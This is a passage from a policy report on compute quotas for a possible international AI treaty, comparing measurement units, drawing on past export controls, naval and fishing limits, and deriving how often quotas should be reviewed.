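Memory matters most when models write long answers. To produce a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Rubin holds 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so it can read all of its memory about 67 times a second. A model that fills the memory and uses all its parameters for every token therefore can't write one answer faster than about 67 tokens a second by ordinary methods, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Serving many users at once produces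 more tokens from each read, but it doesn't raise the limit on a single answer.

Links between chips determine whether a holder can combine them for one large training run. The same 50,000 chips are more useful in one well-connected data center than in fifty separate ones. MIRI's definition of a cluster partly accounts for this by including machines in different places if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second.

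The draft leaves memory out of its unit on the grounds that memory matters less than operations per second. That is defensible for training but weaker for a quota that also covers running agents, because the capacity to run agents rose about 1.8 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic in the year Li measured. US regulators have moved toward counting both memory and operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chip exports to China only for chips below both a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second.

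Exporters must also report each chip's memory capacity, link speed and peak power, and an independent US laboratory must confirm the main specifications, though it may test only a sample from each batch. A treaty body could adopt the same procedure. It could keep the quota in TPP but also collect the memory and link figures, so that the parties can see when TPP is becoming a poor measure of what the chips can do. Combining all these figures into one weighted unit would be a bigger step and would give the parties more to disagree about.

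### Counting the FLOP of a training run

Parties that want to limit training directly need to count its operations. The study by Erben and colleagues, for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods. The hardware method multiplies chips, speed, time and utilization, as in the earlier example of the 10,000-chip quota. The other method starts from the model:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

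The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that includes the extra work long texts require gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. Meta used 16,384 H100s. By the hardware formula, they would need about 68 days at 40% utilization to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

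The two methods don't always agree this closely. Across 23 comparisons, their estimates differed by 1.4× on average, and earlier work found differences of up to 2×. Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. At the average gap of 1.4×, this mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate.

At 10× a year, software drift passes 1.4× in less than two months, so this disagreement barely affects how often to revise a quota. It is more of a problem for enforcement. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, an inspector will struggle to prove that a holder has understated its training by 50%. Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than 10× as implausible enough to be evidence of non-compliance. They also suggest checking both figures against the electricity the run consumed.

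They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the size of their model or dataset. But this method can't separate activities that share a chip, which is a problem if the rules count some activities and exempt others.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much a compute count can depend on which activities are included. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because the moves depended on the state of the model being trained.

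Experts disagree about other activities. Erben and colleagues would leave out experiments that a developer abandons, since these advance the field in general. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on a project, including failed branches and any larger model whose outputs it used for training, because narrower rules would give developers a reason to move work into exempt categories. Their rule is safer for a treaty between rivals. A quota in FLOP/s avoids the question, because abandoned experiments run on the same chips as successful ones.

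### The compute that training units leave out

Running a trained model, known as inference, also takes compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

A developer can get around a training quota by training a smaller model and then letting it reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 with enough extra inference. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and it won't hold for every task, but a developer near its training limit would have good reason to look for tasks where it does.

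*AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that a company answering 2.5 billion prompts a day uses around 10^27 FLOP a year, a hundred times the EU's training threshold. The estimate assumes short exchanges, so reasoning models and agents would push it higher. If a country filled a quota of 790 million TPP with H100s and ran them all year in 16-bit format at 40% utilization, they would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, which could be less than one popular service needs.

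A quota in FLOP/s closes this gap, but it also restricts ordinary use of existing models, which the parties may not want to limit. They could exempt some data centers that are used only for inference, but inspectors would then have to verify what the chips in them are doing. The exemption would also need limits, because the output of those data centers can be used as training data.

### Power and spending

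Electrical power is the hardest of the five quantities to conceal. According to the MIRI draft, data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. The draft describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult below 100.

A meter shows how much electricity a site uses but not whether it went to AI, other computing or cooling. A power quota also lets its holder do more computing with every gain in efficiency. For one AI model, NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from the previous generation. This is a manufacturer's best case, well above the long-run trend of 34 to 40% a year, but the holder would keep whatever part of the gain proved real. With Rubin chips, a 100-megawatt allowance already amounts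 to 5.6 billion TPP, seven times the country quota in the example above.

Spending limits have the advantage that auditors already know how to check accounts. They work best when a developer buys compute from another company, because the invoice may be the only good record of how much the developer used. But prices differ between countries, a state can subsidize its companies, and a firm that designs its own chips can choose what to charge itself for them.

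The reported figure also depends heavily on what the developer counts. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped train it. They also note that developers can trade spending against compute, because data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data written by models is cheap but uses a lot. They propose independent thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer who games one may still cross the other.

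### Which unit suits which purpose

TPP is the best of the five units for a quota on how much compute a state or firm may hold. Inspectors can verify it by counting chips and testing samples, it covers both training and inference, and faster chips don't inflate it much. It also suits parties that mainly want to preserve their relative shares, because it puts different makes and generations of chip on one scale.

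Total training FLOP suits the narrower aim of preventing any single run from producing a model above a certain level. Measuring it requires access to logs that rivals may not grant, so it works better as a second limit than as the quota itself. Power readings can help inspectors find undeclared data centers, and spending records can reveal compute that a holder rents from others, but neither is precise enough to define the quota.

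Parties that choose TPP should define an H100-equivalent in the treaty as 15,840 TPP, specify that TPP is calculated from non-sparse speed in whichever format gives the highest result, and keep that definition fixed between reviews. The unit then remains usable after the last H100 is retired, and negotiators can debate the size of the quota without reopening the definition of the unit.

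## How earlier limits on computers, ships and fishing effort were revised

Limits on warships, fishing fleets and computer exports all applied to technology that kept improving. The closest precedent for a compute quota is the limit the US and its allies set on exports of fast computers. US officials raised it almost a thousandfold in about ten years and then had to abandon the unit it was measured in.

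### Export limits on fast computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export limits through a committee called CoCom. It dissolved in 1994, and a looser forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced it in 1996. In 1991 the US Commerce Department began rating computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a license to ship computers rated above the control level to sensitive countries.

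Manufacturers calculated CTP by multiplying the number of operations a processor could theoretically perform each second by a weight for the length of the numbers, 1/3 + bits/96. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Each additional processor in a machine counted for slightly less than the first. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a Pentium III Xeon chip rated at 1,283 MTOPS. Each extra chip added about 1,100, so a machine with eight was rated at 8,983.

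The table combines levels from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) with levels from White House announcements. From the 1995 decision onward, it shows the levels for "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Time since last change | Growth of civilian level |
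| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | About 2 years | 7.7× |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1 to 2 years | 4.7× |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 45 months | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 7 months | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 6 months | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5 months | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 months | 2.2× |

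On average the level doubled about once a year, but the changes came at irregular intervals. Officials kept the 1995 levels for almost four years and then raised them four times in eighteen months. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) promised a review every six months and set levels meant to last at least that long. That schedule held for three rounds, but the next change took a year and the one after that took more than four years.

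For most of this period the limit rose more slowly than chip speed. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (February 2000), chips in ordinary PCs had become eight times as fast since the 1995 decision took effect in January 1996, or about 1.7× a year. Over the same four years the civilian level rose 2.9-fold. In August the White House put the gain in chip speed at sixteenfold, while the new level was four times the 1996 level.

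The two large increases that followed closed the gap. By January 2002 the civilian level was 27 times its 1996 value, and chips on the same trend would have become roughly 20 to 40 times as fast. The level for military buyers had risen 95-fold, much more than chip speed.

### The wait for Congress

The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which Congress passed in November 1997, slowed revisions. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and agencies then had ten days to demand a license application. To raise this notification level, the president had to send Congress a report and wait six months. The report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, their military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

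Each notification level stayed useful for about six months at most. The level announced in July 1999 took effect on January 23, 2000, nine days before the White House announced a higher one. That higher level took effect on August 14, eleven days after the White House announced its replacement. In October 2000, Congress shortened the wait between announcement and effect to 60 days.

### Evidence or industry pressure

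Officials tried to set each level just above what buyers could easily get anyway, because they reasoned that a lower limit would be impossible to enforce. They did not base the levels on what a foreign military could do with a computer, because national security agencies had found no clear line between computing power that was militarily useful and power that wasn't.

In practice, officials multiplied the speed of a common chip by the number of chips in a common machine. The 1999 levels of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS roughly matched machines with four and eight Pentium chips that Intel expected to be on the market a year later. The January 2002 level matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. The civilian level rose about fifteenfold between the two revisions. Faster chips explain a factor of about 3.9. The remaining factor of 4 came from counting 32 chips instead of eight, which reflected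 a judgment about which machines had become too common to control.

GAO criticized the justification for every revision from 1996 to 2006. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 levels relied on a Stanford University study with no empirical evidence that computers at those levels were uncontrollable. Officials couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. The Commerce Department approved 395 licenses in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, although GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the decline. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's August report mentioned 22 military uses of computers, while a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on machines below the new level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found similar gaps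 in the reports justifying the later revisions they examined.

Industry influence is clearest in the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The review began after a coalition of computer companies sent a letter, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Industry representatives told officials that 32-chip Itanium servers would flood the market in early 2002. The president's report named ten companies that would make them, but when GAO contacted those companies in May, only Unisys was making them. The Commerce Department had not commissioned a formal study of foreign availability. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies. The old limit was also obstructing little trade. In 2001 the department received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

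The Commerce Department replied that a majority of Wassenaar members had proposed removing the limits, so the letter was not the only reason for the review. The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism but argued that exports of fast computers could no longer be controlled in any case, because buyers could link many slower ones into a cluster. GAO had reported the same problem in 2000, when clusters built from uncontrolled parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS and the limit was 28,000. Defense Department analysts disagreed among themselves about how well clusters could replace a single large machine.

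On balance, the evidence supported raising the limits, but forecasts from companies that stood to gain from higher limits largely determined when they rose and by how much. In 2002, nobody in government checked the forecasts before the limit changed.

The frequent increases also strained relations with allies. In 1993 the United States raised the level in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own level only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States raised its level to 190,000 while the Wassenaar level stayed at 28,000. The Commerce Department said the change was a license exception that left the US control level consistent with Wassenaar's. GAO replied that the practical effect was the same, and State Department officials warned that acting alone could make later agreements harder to reach.

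### Why MTOPS had to be replaced

Composite theoretical performance (CTP), the measure used to set the limit, no longer ranked computers correctly, and raising the limit could not fix that. CTP left out the time a processor spent fetching data from memory and the speed of the links between processors. In December 1997, experts convened by the Defense Department found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They advised re-evaluating any such measure every two years.

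The error grew as ordinary chips gained circuits for sound and video, which perform many operations on short numbers. Because CTP included those operations, it overstated the usefulness of cheap machines for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. These machines were expensive and mattered more for national security.

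By 2000 experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS was an obsolete measure of computer performance, but the 1997 law required the government to use it. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that there was no longer an effective way to control computer hardware, and said the administration would have preferred to drop most of the limits. Because of the law, the administration instead raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions.

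The replacement came in April 2006, after the Wassenaar members agreed on it and the president notified Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) defines adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops. APP counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of all others by 0.3. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed about 2.5 trillion operations a second on non-vector processors and about 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

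The 0.3 weight in APP roughly approximated how ordinary machines performed compared with vector machines on a range of programs. In 2002 the State Department dismissed a similar measure as no better than MTOPS and unacceptable to Wassenaar members, but they adopted APP three years later.

APP would be a poor unit for AI because, unlike TPP, it leaves out the low-precision operations that AI chips rely on. It omits them because they were of little use in the simulations that officials worried about in 2006.

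### Tonnage limits on warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was closer to a quota than the computer limits were, because it capped what each party could own. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

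The treaty also controlled how quickly better ships could replace old ones. A party could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and could start building the replacement after seventeen. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed not to start building any new capital ships for ten years.

Article XXI of the Washington Naval Treaty required the United States to arrange a conference to consider revisions "in view of possible technical and scientific developments". The conference was to meet as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. Any party could also call for an earlier conference if a change of circumstances affected its security. The treaty took effect in August 1923, so the scheduled conference was due in the second half of 1931.

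Because the Washington Naval Treaty limited tonnage, designers looked for ways to get more fighting power from each ton. Britain put all nine main guns of HMS *Nelson* forward of the bridge, which shortened the part of the hull that needed the heaviest armor. The treaty allowed parties to rebuild old capital ships only to protect them against attack from the air and from submarines, but Japan went further. In the mid-1930s it gave the battlecruiser *Haruna* new boilers and engines and a longer stern, which raised its top speed from about 27 knots to about 30.

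Navies also built more ships of the types that the treaty did not count toward its limits. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the parties competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. Its definition of an aircraft carrier excluded ships of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan designed the *Ryujo* to take advantage of this.

The powers met in London in 1930, ahead of schedule. They extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 and brought small carriers under the limits. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The new treaty restricted cruisers with 8-inch guns more tightly than those with smaller guns, so Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with 8-inch ones. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would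 leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Japan mainly objected to the size of its share, and better ways of measuring ships would not have settled that objection.

### Limits on fishing effort

Fisheries managers often limit effort instead of catch, for example by giving each boat a number of days at sea. Each year, boats catch more fish per day because their engines, nets, sonar and navigation improve. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep, and it is the same problem as drift in a compute quota.

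Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the Creeping Increase of Vessels' Fishing Power*, combined published estimates and found that fishing power generally grows by 2 to 4% a year. Studies of short periods tended to give higher rates, partly because researchers often study a fleet just after it has adopted an effective new device. Eigaard and colleagues (2014), in *Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, put the average at 3.2% a year.

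Much of the gain from a new device can come after it is installed. Robins, Wang and Die (1998) compared boats in Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery with and without a GPS receiver and a plotter, which displays and records the boat's track. Boats with both devices had about 7% more fishing power at first and 12% more after three years. An inspector who only counted devices would have missed the later gain.

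Small annual gains in fishing power add up. If they average 3.2% a year, a fixed allowance of 100 days is worth 137 of the original days after ten years. To keep the fleet's real effort constant, managers would have to cut the allowance to 73 days by then.

Some fishery managers have corrected for improvements in boats and crews by cutting the number of days allowed at sea. The European Union's 2008 plan for cod counted kilowatt-days (days at sea multiplied by engine power), so a boat with a larger engine used up its allowance faster. That method corrects for bigger engines but not for better sonar or more skillful crews.

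In 2000, the Northern Prawn Fishery switched from rationing hull size and engine power to rationing the length of the rope along the top of the net, which determines the catch more directly. Many other fisheries limit the catch itself, which removes the problem of creep but requires managers to count the fish that boats land and estimate those they discard.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

In all three cases, the parties or regulators had to change what they counted as well as how much they allowed. A revision clause for compute quotas should therefore let reviewers redefine the unit. US officials kept using MTOPS for years after experts had rejected it, partly because the law named the unit and left them no simple way to change it.

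The computer limits also show that a review needs its own data and decisions that take effect quickly. Reviewing the limits every six months achieved little when the law delayed changes by another six months, and officials who relied on companies' forecasts could not tell that the 2002 forecast was wrong. Holders of compute quotas would have similar reasons to slant what they tell a review body.

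The export limits on computers were thresholds for each machine, so buyers could get around them by linking smaller machines. Officials also wanted to keep the limit above what was widely available, so every revision raised it and gave exporters more freedom. Revisions to a compute quota meant to hold capability constant would instead be cuts, and quota holders would push to delay them.

Limits on fishing effort are a better guide to that problem because managers have to cut them as technology improves. But fisheries managers have an advantage that AI regulators lack. If a fleet catches too much in one year, they can often let the stock recover by allowing less fishing later, whereas cutting compute later does not undo the training of a dangerous model.

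The greatest difference is in how fast the technology improves. At 3.2% a year, a fishing fleet takes about 73 years to become ten times as effective. PC chips in the late 1990s, improving at about 1.8× a year, took about four years. Under the central assumption for AI software, a tenfold improvement takes one year. If that rate continued, effective compute would grow a hundred-millionfold during an eight-year wait like the one in the Washington treaty.

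Even the fastest revision schedule in these records would be slow for AI. With chips improving 1.8× a year, the computer limits reviewed every six months from 1999 to 2001 drifted by about 1.3× between revisions. A compute quota would drift that far in about five months if software improved 2× a year, and in less than seven weeks if it improved 10× a year.

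## Setting the interval between reviews

The longest review interval that parties can afford depends on how much drift they will tolerate and how fast a fixed quota gains effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor *r* each year, drift after *T* years is *r*^*T*. It reaches the tolerated factor *k* when

*T* = ln *k* / ln *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the parties can accept a doubling (*k* = 2) and software improves tenfold a year (*r* = 10). Then *T* = 0.693 / 2.303 = 0.30 years, or 3.6 months. The table gives the longest interval, in months, for other values.

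| Tolerated drift (*k*) | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2× | 12.0 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 3× | 19.0 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 10× | 39.9 | 25.2 | 12.0 | 6.7 |

The last column uses MIRI's weighted mean. At 50× a year, the top of the planning range, the intervals are about 5% longer.

Parties can review a quota less often if they start with a stricter one. Setting it at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous leaves room for tenfold drift, so if drift is 10× a year, they need only one review a year. At that rate, the threefold buffer between MIRI's limit and DeepSeek-V3's training compute would last only 5.7 months.

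The right value of *r* depends on the purpose of the quota. If the parties want effective compute to double each year while software improves tenfold, they should use *r* = 5, because effective compute under an unchanged quota would outgrow the target by a factor of five each year. If they can tolerate being off by a factor of two, they can wait 5.2 months between reviews. If they want to preserve relative shares, only differences in the holders' rates of improvement matter. For example, if one state's software improves 3× a year and another's 2×, their ratio drifts by 1.5× a year, so a tolerance of 1.5× allows yearly reviews.

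Drift also continues between the day reviewers collect their data and the day a new quota takes effect. The parties should subtract this delay from *T* unless the new quota already allows for it. A 60-day wait like the one Congress imposed on US computer limits in 2000 would take up more than half of a 3.6-month interval. The earlier six-month wait would be longer than the whole interval.

### Weighing drift against the cost of reviews

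The formula above treats drift as harmless up to *k* and unacceptable beyond it, and it ignores what reviews cost. A simple cost model needs three quantities:

- *c* is the cost of one review, including staff, data collection, negotiation and disruption to holders' plans.
- *a* sets how much drift costs. The yearly loss is *a* × (ln drift)², so *a* is the yearly loss when drift stands at about 2.7×, where the logarithm equals 1.
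- *g* = ln *r* is the rate at which the logarithm of drift grows. It is 0.69 at 2× a year, 2.3 at 10× and 3.9 at 50×. (The first section used the same letter for the parties' growth target.)

The logarithm gives a quota that is half the intended size the same penalty as one that is double. Squaring it makes the penalty for large errors disproportionately greater than for small ones.

A time *t* after a review, the logarithm of drift is *gt* and the yearly loss is *ag*²*t*². Averaged over an interval *T*, that comes to *ag*²*T*²/3. Reviews cost *c*/*T* a year, so

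total yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *ag*²*T*²/3

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = (3*c* / 2*ag*²)^(1/3)

Doubling *g* shortens the interval by 37%, rather than by half, because it quadruples *g*² and the cube root of a quarter is 0.63. Doubling *g* is a large change because it squares the yearly growth factor, for example from 3× to 9×.

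Nobody has measured *c* or *a* for a compute quota. To show what the formula implies, we express the cost of a review as a share of *L*, the yearly loss from tenfold drift. The intervals are again in months.

| Software progress | Review costs 1% of *L* | Review costs 10% of *L* | 10% of *L*, quota set for mid-period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× a year | 6.6 | 14.2 | 22.5 |
| 3× a year | 4.8 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
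| 10× a year | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| 50× a year | 2.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

The cheapest interval is fairly insensitive to errors in the inputs. It changes by a factor of 3.2 between improvement rates of 2× and 50× a year, compared with 5.6 under the first formula. If the parties underestimate the cost of a review by half, they choose an interval only about 21% too short. For the same reason, making reviews cheaper has a limited effect. If the parties cut the cost of each review to an eighth by delegating routine work to a technical body, they should review twice as often.

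Total cost is lowest at the interval where the parties spend twice as much on reviews each year as they lose to drift. A review body can use this ratio as a rough check on its schedule. If reviews cost far more than twice the losses from drift, they are too frequent.

The cost model is a poor guide for a quota meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability, because it treats a quota that is too loose as no worse than one that is too strict, even though only a quota that is too loose can have irreversible consequences. Parties with that aim should use the first formula to set the maximum interval, and the cost formula only to decide whether to review more often.

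### Setting the quota for the middle of the period

Reviewers usually set the quota at the level that is right that day, so it becomes too loose as chips and algorithms improve. They could instead choose the level that will be right halfway to the next review, which would make the quota somewhat too strict at first and somewhat too loose later.

This reduces the average squared error to a quarter, from *g*²*T*²/3 to *g*²*T*²/12. The interval that minimizes total yearly cost grows by a factor of the cube root of four, making it about 59% longer, and the minimum cost falls by 37%.

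Suppose a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents is meant to hold capability constant, with reviews every six months and software improving 10× a year. If the parties leave the quota at 10,000, effective compute reaches 3.2 times the intended level by the next review. If they set it at about 5,600, effective compute starts at 0.56 times the intended level and ends at 1.8 times. If they choose that lower quota but software actually improves 50× a year, effective compute ends at 4.0 times the intended level. With yearly reviews and a quota lowered to match, the same mistake would take it to almost 16 times.

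Parties that want effective compute never to exceed a ceiling should set the quota for the end of the period, at about 3,200 in this example. This doesn't lengthen the optimal interval, because it changes the direction of the errors but not their size.

For a quota meant to hold capability constant, a reasonable default is to review it every six months and set it at the level that will be right midway between reviews. A year between reviews is too long unless the parties start with a buffer of about a factor of ten.

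### What laws and proposals prescribe

Most rules and proposals concern compute thresholds. Some set review intervals as short as a couple of months, and others set none. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least every year, covering the thresholds, the lists of controlled technologies, the methods for detecting violations, and whether the rules are achieving their goals. They cite the US program that controls dangerous pathogens and toxins as a possible model. By law, that program must review its list at least every two years. If a compute limit drifted 10× a year, it would drift a hundredfold in two years.

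The EU can revise its threshold but has no timetable for doing so. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to act only "when necessary". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

For more than a year, the Commission has faced the question of whether to update its threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI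 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April, even though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

An outdated threshold is less of a problem for the EU than an outdated quota would be for its parties. The Commission can correct individual mistakes by classifying a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, but a quota on total holdings has no equivalent mechanism.

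California has a timetable but gives its reviewers less power. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update this definition, but only the legislature can change it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state office update the thresholds itself, but the governor vetoed it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts.

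| Rule or proposal | Interval | Who changes the limit | Drift between reviews at 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heim and Koessler | At least every couple of months | Regulator | About 1.5× |
| Sastry and colleagues | At least yearly | Regulator | Up to 10× |
| EU AI Act | None | European Commission | No upper limit |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly recommendation | State legislature | 10× or more |

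*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All the agencies said that reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and more often where the underlying science or technology was changing. The survey didn't identify the best frequency, and the agencies mostly worked in fields that change more slowly than AI.

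The same article describes a way to shorten the delay after a decision. Congress can authorize an agency to put a new rule into force first and collect public comments afterwards. A treaty could similarly let a revised quota apply while a party's objection is pending.

Reviewers also need a method for choosing the new level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel track scores on a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel would adjust the limit, adding a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The margin also matters for the interval, since one unusual model can make progress look far faster than it is, as the comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed.

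### Moving thresholds, fixed reviews and continuous assessment

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep the EU threshold current. One is to tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold then moves automatically, but developers can't be sure where it will be next year. This method also misses gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main thing a quota has to correct for. It would work even less well under a binding quota, because if the quota holds down the largest runs, a limit tied to those runs will barely move while software keeps improving.

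Fixed reviews, once or twice a year, leave time to consult experts and weigh evidence. Predictable dates help developers plan but also let them time their actions around the review. If a breakthrough comes just after a review, the quotas don't account for it until the next one.

Under continuous assessment, a permanent expert body monitors developments and adjusts the threshold when the evidence justifies it. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this approach. They argue that such a body would notice trends that occasional reviews miss, build its own technical expertise, respond quickly to breakthroughs, and give other countries a standing partner to coordinate with. They accept that developers would face more uncertainty, because a change could bring a model under new obligations with little warning.

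Their executive summary makes the more conventional recommendation of two reviews a year, supported by continuous assessment, with the option of an extra review when something important changes.

That combination suits a treaty better than continuous assessment alone. States might let a permanent body measure progress all year, but they are unlikely to let it cut their holdings at any time. The body would also need a lot of staff. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the law they work under doesn't even require them to verify how many chips anyone owns.

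Drafters can use the study's procedures but should not adjust quotas in the same direction as it adjusts its threshold. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator with limited staff can examine them properly. In their highest projection, 2,007 models would pass 10^25 FLOP by August 2026. Because training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that tracks the largest models has to rise. They would lower it only as a last resort, since that would bring many older models under the rules.

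A quota that holds capability constant has to fall. Suppose two limits start at 10^26 FLOP, the level that Erben and colleagues recommend. If one rises fourfold a year and the other falls tenfold a year, then after two years the first is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the second is 10^24 FLOP, which is 1,600 times lower.

The study's figures for the interval don't apply directly to quotas either. In the study, a threshold reviewed every six months must anticipate about twofold growth, which matches the formula's result for *k* = 2 and *r* = 4. But with software improving 10× a year, a quota drifts by 3.2× in six months. A late review also has different consequences, since an outdated tracking threshold gives the regulator too many models to examine, whereas an outdated quota lets its holder train a more capable model than the parties intended.

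### How holders can exploit known review dates

Under a fixed quota, chips are most useful just before a review, because software has had the longest time to improve. A holder that expects the review to cut its quota has a second reason to schedule its largest training run for the end of the period. If reviews are yearly and software efficiency improves 10× a year, a 90-day run that starts nine months after a review can use methods 5.6 times as efficient as those available on the review date, and it finishes just before the cut. With reviews every three months, the gain from waiting is at most 1.8×. The cost formula assumes that holders use their compute evenly, so it understates the loss when they wait.

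A quota on total FLOP makes waiting easier, because the holder can save its allowance and use it all on one late run. The parties can prevent this by releasing the allowance in monthly installments that expire if unused.

If reviewers base new quotas on what each party already owns or has recently used, every holder gains by buying more chips or running them harder before the review. Using a baseline of ownership or use from before the negotiations began removes that incentive. A holder can still use spare capacity before a cut to generate synthetic training data, which remains useful after the chips go offline. Smaller and more frequent cuts reduce what a holder can gain this way.

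Selective disclosure is harder to prevent. Erben and colleagues see it as a risk under all three of their approaches, because developers can choose what to reveal, and when, to influence the threshold. If a quota is set to hold capability constant, holders gain by hiding progress, since a lower measured rate means a smaller cut to their quota. When one rate applies to everyone, all holders share that interest. If they conceal six months of progress at 10× a year, the new quota will be 3.2 times too large.

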